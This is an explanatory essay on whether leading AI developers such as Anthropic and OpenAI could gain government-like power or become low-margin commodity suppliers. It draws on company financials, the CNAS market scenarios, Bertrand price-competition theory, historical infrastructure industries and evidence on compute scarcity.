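# Whether Leading AI Companies Will Rival Governments or Become Commodity Businesses

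## The two outcomes and where the leading companies stand

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), places OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) at the front, with Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in contention behind them. Some people who follow frontier developers closely expect them to gain wealth and power comparable to a state's. Others expect them to end up like airlines or electricity suppliers, selling something nearly everyone uses for little more than it costs to provide.

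### The dispute of August 2026

The two expectations came into public conflict in August 2026, when Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, told the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had passed on a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Baker's version of the remark as "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker took it as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use very powerful AI. David Sacks, a cohost of the podcast and formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, called it "hubristic".

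Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called the story "completely false", and the company's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but argued that the larger issue was how many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. The story is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks, because it is hearsay and Baker named none of the people he heard it from. It is better evidence that some investors find it plausible that one AI company could take over the rest of the economy.

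Amodei replied on X on 15 August but did not mention the alleged remark, as Sacks soon pointed out. Most of the reply was about regulation. Baker had posed a choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely, which Amodei called a false choice. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak individuals better than mob justice does. He said Anthropic tries to back rules that slow frontier developers and spare their smaller rivals, citing SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

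Amodei conceded that AI by its structure "tends to concentrate power", for reasons unrelated to regulation. He attributed this to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power, which favours whoever has the most. He thought open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, help somewhat but mostly shift power towards the owners of chips. He wanted "rules of the road" that would address AI's dangers, constrain the frontier developers and still leave room for open weights. In Kahn's paraphrase, he also held that a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies. Baker had partly blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, but *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed it to a long-standing distrust of companies,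 governments and the technology industry.

Amodei had raised similar concerns before. In February, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported his unease at an "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the industry. The Wire summarises an essay from earlier in the year in which he warned that wealth could concentrate until a small group effectively set public policy, and suspected that this had already begun. These statements do not settle what he said in private, since he could both fear an outcome and expect it, but they show that the head of a leading developer considers the state-like outcome a real possibility.

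### What a government's influence consists of

"As powerful as a government" is too vague to test. It helps to break a government's influence into parts and ask about each.

Income is the obvious one. A government taxes, and people must pay. A company has to find buyers, and can lose them.

Coercion is the government power that companies most clearly lack. Governments have police, prisons and armies, and Gertz and Kilcrease treat the state as a different kind of AI customer because it has a monopoly on the use of force. No frontier developer controls anything similar, although several sell software to government bodies that do.

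The evidence on rule-making is more mixed. Every developer writes terms of use, as ordinary businesses do. But in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software vulnerabilities, and offered it only to approved users for defensive work. Deciding who may have a tool with military uses looks a lot like export licensing, and in this case a private company made the decision at its own discretion.

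Companies can also control what others depend on. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* story that the British government has been assessing the economic and security damage it would suffer if it lost access to American frontier models. A supplier that could cause such damage by withdrawing has leverage even if it never does so.

The last part is freedom from outside control, which the British case also illustrates. The Trump administration's temporary restriction in June on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 partly prompted the review. Britain depended on Anthropic, and the US government could cut off its access. A special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder business, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That limits investors' control, but no class of share protects a company from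 a government.

A company can have any of these without the others, so evidence about one of them (usually money) often misleads people about the rest.

### Five places a company could end up

The two outcomes in the debate are the best-known points on a wider range:

- A commodity supplier sells models that buyers can swap for a rival's at a price near cost. Society may depend on the industry as heavily as it depends on electricity while depending on no single firm in it.
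- In an ordinary oligopoly a few firms sell somewhat different products at healthy profits, as Boeing and Airbus have done in large airliners. Competition and the law hold them both in check.
- A dominant platform is a company that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. Apple and Google occupy this position in phone apps, where they set the terms and take a cut. This is private rule-making on a large scale, without any coercion.
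- A state-like company has some powers that governments normally keep for themselves. The English East India Company is the standard historical case: it had its own army, and from 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal.
- A company absorbed by the state may build systems just as powerful, but the government owns or directs them. The East India Company met this end too, when the British Crown took over its territories and troops in 1858.

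Whether a company becomes a commodity supplier or a dominant platform depends mostly on economics, namely whether rivals can match its product and whether customers can leave. The further step from platform to state-like company is mostly political, and no amount of revenue guarantees it. A company that comes close to taking that step also gives its government a strong reason to step in, so the last two entries may be more like each other than either is like an ordinary oligopoly.

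### How developers earn money

The AI industry has four layers of business, often called "the stack". The bottom layer is chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The second layer is cloud companies, which put the chips in data centres and rent out the computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have about two-thirds of the general cloud market. The third layer is models, and the top layer is applications, the products people use, such as chatbots and coding tools. Google works at every level. Anthropic trains models and sells applications but rents much of its computing.

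AI developers make money in several ways. Individuals and firms pay for subscriptions, and software companies pay by the token (a short piece of text) to connect their products to a model through an API (application programming interface). Some developers sell advertising, and governments are also customers. A developer can also keep a model to itself and use it to make money in another business, such as financial trading. DeepSeek began as a side project of a Chinese algorithmic trading firm. Gertz and Kilcrease report that industry insiders generally expect businesses to become the biggest source of revenue.

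Developers have two kinds of cost to set against this income. Research and training are a fixed cost, which is the same whether a developer serves one customer or a billion. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, adds a marginal cost for each request. The commodity argument starts from the gap between the two. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in June that developers earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, and then competition arrives and margins shrink. Evidence on prices is needed to judge how thin those margins are.

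Large profits from AI may not go to the developers. The chipmaker NVIDIA took in $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and kept more than half of it as net profit. AI could transform the economy and enrich chipmakers while competition among the companies that train the models drives their prices down to cost. Airlines also changed the world, but their shareholders have had mixed returns.

### The CNAS scenarios

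Gertz and Kilcrease drew on dozens of confidential interviews with developers, chip and data-centre companies, investors, economists and officials. They describe possible market structures without trying to predict which will emerge, although they hint at a favourite.

Gertz and Kilcrease describe two extremes. In one, a single developer captures the market for models through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does more and more of the work of training its successor, so that a small lead compounds until no rival is close. In the other, "fast followers" such as DeepSeek train good models for a fraction of the leaders' cost, and small new laboratories look for methods that need less computing, until leading models are effectively commodities. If followers can copy cheaply, however, the leaders lose their reason to pay for the next generation, and progress might slow. Gertz and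 Kilcrease leave open how far the followers could get without distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

They call an outcome between the two extremes "perhaps the most likely scenario". In it, high entry costs keep the market from becoming open and commoditised, but no company gains an entrenched dominant position.

The paper also describes a split market, which may be its most useful idea because it allows both outcomes to happen at once. Most consumers and businesses buy "good enough" models, which offer perhaps 80% of frontier performance at about 10% of the price, and that part of the market is a commodity business. A smaller group, such as advanced research laboratories, pays for the best models. According to one analysis cited in the paper, open-weight models already have about 30% of the market, at prices about 90% below those of closed equivalents.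 A developer in this split market could report unimpressive financial results and still own the one system that a defence ministry worries about, so its sales would be a poor guide to its power.

If one company held a monopoly, governments could more easily keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and hostile states. But the monopolist would be too big to fail and could resist rules it disliked; Gertz and Kilcrease compare relying on it to hoping for a benign autocrat. A fully dispersed market would remove that leverage but make access much harder to control. With a few suppliers, customers can respond to abuse by switching. That seems to be a sound check on prices and contract terms, but a weaker one when the suppliers want the same thing from a legislature, since customers could only switch to another company that wants it too.

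The monopolist in the CNAS scenarios is also much less powerful than the East India Company was. It has leverage over a government, which partly depends on it and can't fully control it, but it has no troops and no power to tax. The scenarios describe markets, and market forces alone can make a company a dominant platform at most. To show a company gaining more power than that, a scenario would also have to cover politics.

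### How big the companies are

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). In the third quarter alone it was $17 billion, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). Such growth can stop suddenly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

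Annualised revenue, or the run rate, usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a company can announce a $50 billion run rate without ever having taken in $50 billion in a year. High revenue also doesn't mean a company is profitable. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although much of that was a one-off charge.

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in different markets. OpenAI is ahead with consumers and announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share, which is a strong position but well short of a monopoly. The market is also young. Gertz and Kilcrease cite US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18% of American businesses used AI for any function.

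Investors value Anthropic for much more than its present business. It was worth $380 billion in February, as Quartz (2026) reports, and $965 billion in a May funding round. In November it held the largest initial public offering on record, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for $93.5 billion. Two days before trading began, it had still planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

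Anthropic's offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Bonifacic, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed that day just above $97. OpenAI, still private, was heading for a valuation of $852 billion in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and its latest target is $1.25 trillion. SpaceX reached $1.25 trillion after it merged with xAI in February, but most of that company is rockets and satellites.

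### Comparing a company with a country

A value of $1.5 trillion does not make Anthropic bigger than Indonesia, whose gross domestic product is roughly $1.4 trillion. Comparing the two figures greatly overstates Anthropic's size.

GDP measures the value of what a country produces in one year, while a company's market value is the price today of owning it, which depends on what investors expect it to earn over its whole future. Market value is therefore properly compared with a country's total wealth, which is usually several times its GDP.

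In Anthropic's first two weeks on the market, its shares rose from roughly $82 in late November to above $110 on 1 December. The company has about 18 billion shares (the $1.5 trillion valuation divided by the $83 price), so its value grew by some $500 billion in a week. Anthropic produced nothing worth that much in those seven days; the price rose because investors changed their expectations about the future.

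The company figure that does match GDP is value added:

value added = revenue − purchases from other companies

A company's value added is its revenue minus what it buys from other companies, and it goes mainly to wages, profits and the replacement of worn-out equipment. GDP is essentially the sum of value added across every producer in a country, so the two measure the same thing. The subtraction matters a lot for a developer that rents its computing, because the money it pays for cloud capacity counts as the output of the cloud company and, further down the supply chain, the chip designer.

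At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion of revenue a year. Its value added must be lower, because that excludes payments to suppliers. To illustrate, if half of the revenue went to suppliers, value added would be $34 billion, or about 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Even if all of the revenue counted as value added, Indonesia's economy would be 20 times as large.

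Comparing revenue with tax receipts is rougher, but it is closer to the question of power because both are income an organisation can direct. By this measure Anthropic matches a small rich state such as New Zealand, whose central government collects about $70 billion a year in tax. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in its 2025 fiscal year, more than 75 times Anthropic's annual revenue pace. The comparison overstates Anthropic's power, because much of its revenue is already committed to computing and it can lose customers whenever a rival releases a better model, a risk New Zealand does not face with its taxpayers.

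Growth could change these ratios quickly, and people who expect state-like companies are mostly relying on it. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter. Eight such quarters in a row would multiply revenue by more than 25, taking it from $68 billion to around $1.7 trillion by late 2028. Anthropic's own forecast for 2028 is far lower, at $190 billion to $200 billion, as reported by Benzinga. That would be less than 4% of what the US federal government collected in 2025.

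The November share sales raised $119.5 billion before expenses, well over a year of New Zealand's taxes. But a company can sell each share only once, and only while investors expect future profits. Part of the money came from businesses that sell Anthropic chips and computing, and some of it will go back to them.

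## How price competition could turn AI models into a commodity

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand concluded that two companies are enough to push the price down to marginal cost if they sell identical products and compete only on price. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because people would expect companies with only one competitor to be able to charge more. This result is the main theoretical reason for expecting AI models to become a commodity.

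### Two sellers of the same model

Suppose developers A and B sell models that customers cannot tell apart. Each spends c dollars per million tokens to answer requests, and either could serve the whole market. Customers buy from the cheaper developer and split evenly if the prices match.

If A and B both start at a price p well above c, A can roughly double its sales by cutting its price by a cent, because all of B's customers will switch. A loses only a cent per sale. B now sells nothing, but it can win every customer back by charging a cent less than A. Each company has the same reason to undercut the other at every price above c, so no such price lasts.

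The cutting stops at c. A company that charged less would lose money on every token, and one that charged more would have no customers. A year's profit is

profit = (p − c) × tokens sold − F

where F is the fixed cost of research and training. When p equals c, the first part is zero however many tokens the company sells, so each company loses F.

Suppose inference costs $2 per million tokens, each developer spends $10 billion a year on training, and customers buy 5,000 trillion tokens a year whatever the price.

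| Price per million tokens | Yearly result for each company if both charge it | Result for a company that goes slightly lower |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 billion profit | almost $30 billion profit |
| $6 | break even | almost $10 billion profit |
| $4 | $5 billion loss | just short of breaking even |
| $2 | $10 billion loss | slightly more than $10 billion loss |

Both companies keep cutting their prices below $6, where they break even, because the training bill is the same at every price and so doesn't affect which price is best. At $4 each company loses $5 billion a year, but A can eliminate nearly all of its loss by charging $3.99.

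Real customers buy more when prices fall, but the extra sales add no profit if the margin is zero. Companies that foresee this might never pay to train a model, so the same theory can also lead to a market with very few developers.

### What a better model is worth

Now suppose A's model is better, and customers will pay up to d dollars more per million tokens for it. B loses money on each sale if it charges less than c, so A can charge up to c + d without losing customers to B.

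If the difference is worth $3 per million tokens in the example above, A can charge just under $5. It sells all the tokens, earns about $15 billion over the cost of inference and has $5 billion left after paying for training. B sells nothing and loses the $10 billion it spent on training. If A's lead were worth less than $2 per million tokens, A couldn't pay for its training.

A also makes this profit only while it is ahead, earning $1.25 billion a month until B catches up and nothing above cost afterwards. It therefore needs an eight-month lead to recover its yearly training bill. With a six-month lead, it would lose $2.5 billion that year. So how quickly rivals copy a new model matters as much as how good the model is.

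Customers also differ in how much they will pay for the improvement, so A has to choose between charging a few of them a high price and charging many a low price. B supplies the rest at cost. The result is the split market that the CNAS paper describes.

*Unit economics vs. the singularity*, an essay adapted from a reply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the best developers can compete on capability while models keep improving. If progress slows, cheaper rivals catch up and everyone competes on price, so Anthropic might end up closer to Walmart's 3% profit margin than to Microsoft's 43%. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a slowdown would probably also reduce training costs. Developers could then survive on low prices, though they would never recover what they spent on earlier models.

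### How well AI inference fits the theory

Bertrand's result doesn't hold in most markets because at least one of his assumptions fails. *Up the Stack* (Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, 2026) argues that AI inference meets those assumptions unusually well.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that behave and perform similarly. Customers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks, and for a growing share of tasks an open-weight model is good enough. Apple, by contrast, avoids competing on measurable features such as megapixels and sells the experience of using its products.

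Developers spend about the same to reach a given quality because new training methods spread quickly. Location does little to protect them from competition, since they can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had a town to itself. They can also change prices whenever they like. Railways and utilities sometimes colluded to keep prices up, but Narayanan and Kapur think developers would struggle to do so because many cheaper models are just below the frontier. Customers can also switch providers easily, often by using routing software that works with any of them.

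The claim that the models are interchangeable seems the weakest of these. Similar benchmark scores do not prove that customers are indifferent to which model they use. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that open models are noticeably worse at real office work, regardless of their benchmark scores. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.95 per million tokens of input and $4 per million of output, while Anthropic's Opus cost $5 and $25. Yet the analysis found that Kimi put very little downward pressure on Opus's price. Customers would not pay five or six times as much for an identical product. This comparison is weaker evidence about the three leading developers, whose models are closer to each other than to Kimi.

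Bertrand's model also assumes that companies set prices only once, as Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge. Companies that set prices every month can learn that each cut provokes another, and keep prices high without agreeing to. Published price lists make this easier because each company can immediately see when another cuts its prices. Recent behaviour suggests that AI companies are not keeping prices high in this way. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Bloomberg report that attributes part of OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to "aggressive price cuts".

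### Six earlier industries

Narayanan and Kapur add a historical argument based on six industries that required huge investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chipmaking. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity captured little of the value it created. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital up to 1860, counting indirect returns, but many went bankrupt after capacity caught up with demand. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as profit.

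Cloud computing and chipmaking turned out better for their owners. Cloud companies made it expensive to leave, for example by charging customers to move their data out. TSMC became almost the only company able to make the most advanced chips. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedikt Evans connects this to the cost of a leading chip factory, which doubled about every four years while the number of companies at the frontier fell from dozens to one. Even so, TSMC made a profit of $53 billion last year, less than half of Apple's. A supplier can have a near-monopoly on something the whole economy needs and still collect a modest share of the benefit.

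Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, disputes the lesson that Narayanan and Kapur draw from the other cases. They report that he sees regulation as the main reason railways, electricity suppliers and telecom companies could not keep more of the value they created. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives a somewhat broader explanation. American law eventually made railways charge by weight and distance, so they could not take a larger cut from a farmer whose land had become more productive. Electricity companies likewise charged regulated rates per kilowatt-hour, whatever a factory made with the power. These companies also knew little about their customers' businesses and would have found it hard to go into farming or manufacturing themselves.

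Kshirsagar's objection is strongest for electricity, where regional suppliers were monopolies, so rate regulation can explain their limited profits but competition cannot. It is weaker for railways, which had been going bankrupt since the 1870s. By Kshirsagar's own account, American rail regulation began in 1887 and took nearly two more decades to have much effect. The fibre crash came mainly from overbuilding. Airlines are the clearest case for Bertrand's theory, since American regulators protected them from price competition until 1978 and fares fell afterwards. The history therefore supports the theory in perhaps three of the six industries, fewer than Narayanan and Kapur's count suggests. They accept that the historical record is open to dispute, and treat the theory as an additional reason to expect thin margins.

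No regulator caps the price of tokens, so if regulation was what held the railways back, AI infrastructure companies may keep much more of the value than railways did. Kshirsagar notes that the large cloud companies can see which applications are succeeding on their systems and launch competing ones. He expects most of the gains to go to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as junior partners.

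Evans prefers to compare AI with mobile data rather than fibre. Most of the cost of fibre was in digging the holes, while a mobile network, like an AI service, needs more equipment as traffic grows. Mobile traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude in 20 years. The industry takes in a trillion dollars a year and invests $200 billion of it, but its share prices have stayed flat because the companies whose services run over the networks captured the value.

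### Could volume make up for thin margins?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI companies can't rely on high sales to make up for thin margins. They take an estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, assume a net margin of 5% and allow five years to recoup the money. Recovering $4 trillion would take $0.8 trillion in profit a year, which requires $16 trillion in annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of world GDP.

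The investment figure is plausible. *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class* (Tews, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031. The problem is the use of net margin, which is what remains of revenue after all costs, including depreciation. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years of its use. If $8 trillion of equipment lasts five years, its owners subtract $1.6 trillion a year before they report any profit. A company that breaks even has therefore already recovered that year's share of its investment from customers. Narayanan and Kapur require the remaining profit to cover the same investment again, so they count it twice.

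*The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, allows a rough correction to Narayanan and Kapur's figure. It estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, or $8.5 billion a year if the construction cost is spread over five years. An investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion would pay for 105 to 210 such data centres, which would cost $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year in total. With a 5% margin, the required revenue is about $0.9 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year, roughly a seventeenth of Narayanan and Kapur's figure. Salaries and other costs would add to this, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap.

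One defense of the original calculation is that a company continually replacing worn-out chips needs its depreciation money for the replacements, so only the net profit is available to investors. But recovering the whole investment from that profit in five years means a return of 20% a year, far more than infrastructure owners normally get.

Their conclusion is sounder than their arithmetic. At a 5% margin, revenue of $1.9 trillion would produce a profit of about $94 billion. Because equipment loses value steadily, investors would on average have about half of their $8 trillion still invested, so they would earn about 2.4% a year. To earn 10%, they would need a profit of $400 billion a year, which is an 18% margin on revenue of about $2.2 trillion. That revenue is conceivable, although it is 20 times what Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in during the third quarter of 2026. But price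 competition between identical products would eliminate an 18% margin.

### What has happened to prices

Prices have fallen fast by every measure, but estimates of the rate vary widely. A quality-adjusted price index for language models in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more. One ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another study found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

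Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure measures. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for reaching a fixed score, so one cheap new model can change its figure a lot. The OECD index covers the whole language model market, including expensive models near the frontier. Customers content with last year's quality see roughly the 13-fold fall in price, while those who always want the best model see a much smaller one.

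Bertrand's prediction is about the gap between price and cost, so neither figure tests it. Prices can fall 13-fold with no loss of margin if costs fall as fast. In November 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of the previous Opus models, yet Nishball and colleagues think its margin on Opus rose because inference had become much cheaper. In their tests, software improvements alone let the same chip produce 14 times as many tokens per second. NVIDIA's newer system produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as its older one and cost only about 70% more to own and run, so each token cost around a tenth as much.

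The cost of a task depends on the price of each token and the number of tokens used, and the OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens. A customer's AI bill can therefore rise even as token prices collapse. This can benefit the developer if it still makes a profit on each token.

The turnover among leading models is more direct evidence of competition. The OECD tracks an "economic frontier" of models that offer the best performance for their price, so a cheap and fairly modest model can be on it. Over three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and each typically stayed for only a few months. If the lead in the earlier example were that short, A would lose money.

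Price cuts have also begun to show in company accounts, though not yet on the scale of a price war. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts cost Anthropic around a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

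### What has happened to margins

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is the best figure for testing the theory. In Bertrand's market it would be close to zero. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the first four months of 2026. Evans wrote in July that reports usually put margins in the industry at 40% to 50%. A company with a 70% margin charges more than three times its direct cost, and one with a 45% margin charges a little less than twice its direct cost.

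Anthropic's finances allow a rough check that doesn't rely on either estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, for training and inference together. Its revenue was $17 billion. Even if all its computing had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have kept about 41% of its revenue after paying for it. This leaves out other costs of serving customers, such as the share that cloud partners take of the sales they make, but Anthropic was still charging well above marginal cost. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its revenue came from selling tokens, the business Narayanan and Kapur consider most exposed to price competition.

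It is harder to tell whether the companies recover their fixed costs. The table shows their third-quarter results, from Nolan and Dina. The adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and, for Anthropic, charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
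| Adjusted operating margin | 15% (19% in the second quarter) | −109% (−150% in the second quarter) |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that without the adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI's share-based pay came to another $2.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The companies also calculate revenue differently, since Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

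Two identical companies in Bertrand's market would do equally badly, but Anthropic roughly broke even while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's loss does not show that price competition has forced it to sell tokens at cost, because a developer can earn a good margin on every request and still lose billions on research, training and free users. Anthropic's results fit the version of the theory with a quality lead, in which customers pay extra for a model they prefer and the premium roughly covers the cost of staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

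Narayanan and Kapur would not accept any of these results as a refutation, because their prediction is about a mature industry. That is reasonable, since railways also earned good returns before their margins collapsed, but it makes the prediction hard to test until the AI industry matures.

### Whether scarce computing protects margins

Bertrand assumed that either seller could serve every customer, and the economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that the result depends on this assumption. Suppose A and B can each supply only 2,000 trillion tokens, but customers want 5,000 trillion. Once both are selling all they can, a lower price only attracts requests they cannot answer. They do better by raising prices until some customers give up, so the price depends on what the remaining customers will pay rather than on what a token costs to produce.

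Nishball and colleagues argue that AI is in this position and will stay there for the foreseeable future. No developer has enough chips to serve the whole market, so none needs to win customers by cutting its margin. They point out that Anthropic had been turning business away by restricting Claude Code to expensive subscriptions and blocking some outside software from using it. They also expected demand for TSMC's advanced production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) likewise found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

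SemiAnalysis cites its own spending as evidence that customers will pay more. The firm says it spends about 30% as much on tokens as on its staff, and would pay six times the list price of Anthropic's Mythos model for a faster version. But SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry and is hardly a typical customer, so its example shows only that some buyers would accept much higher prices.

A shortage of chips can make a lead in model quality more valuable. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that developers could charge a large premium for a model that makes better use of scarce chips. For example, suppose company A's model needs one hour of chip time for a task and company B's needs two. The same technical lead saves the customer $3 per task when an hour costs $3, and $30 when an hour costs $30.

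The weakness of the scarcity argument is that developers buy computing as well as sell it. Nishball and colleagues report that the price of renting NVIDIA's H100 chip on a one-year contract had risen 40% since October 2025. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which by its own account cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It blamed its operating loss mainly on this spending, and its adjusted margin fell. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), from the same firm as Nishball and colleagues, had forecast a better quarter, which proved correct only on the adjusted figures. In a shortage, the largest gains go to whoever owns the scarce chips or rented them early. Nishball and colleagues think NVIDIA and TSMC could charge much more than they do, and if they did, much of the developers' margin would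 pass to them.

The shortage may not last, either. Evans expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres, and notes that the surge in demand in early 2026 came almost entirely from software development. OpenAI's price cuts are also hard to explain if every seller is at capacity. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* acknowledges that forecasts of scarcity have a poor record, citing the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who lost a 1980 bet that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade.

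Anthropic is preparing for computing power to remain scarce. Rijo reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. This should replace its expensive short-term contracts, whose cost rises and falls with sales, but Anthropic must pay most of the new cost whatever its sales, which could hurt it badly if supply overtook demand. On Epoch AI's figures, running a data centre costs only about a tenth of the full yearly cost of building and running it. Owners with idle machines would gain from selling at any price above that tenth, so prices could fall far below what they need to recover their investment. The glut would probably be shorter than the one in fibre, because Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, whereas much of the fibre laid in the 1990s is still in use.

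## How quickly rivals catch up with the leading models

A developer can charge extra for a better model only until a rival matches it. The calendar lead is the number of months the rival takes to do so, and the capability lead is how much more the leader's system can do at a given moment. If the whole field speeds up, a rival that stays four months behind falls further behind in capability.

### How a lead erodes

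Published research gives rivals ideas, but papers usually leave out the training data, much of the engineering and the failed experiments. Sometimes rivals learn only that an idea works. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it was trained. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

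Researchers who change jobs take some of that unwritten knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic now reports more revenue than OpenAI. But a new company still needs computing power and a large team that works well together. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, made Inkling 2 Small, which was the best American open-weight model until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, ranks both models below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. He also quotes Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, as saying that talent is scarcer than money. Patel thinks Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have regularly fallen behind Chinese developers while spending more.

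A rival can also learn from the leading model through distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as a cheap way to pass skills to a smaller model with little loss of performance. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) distilled Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach.

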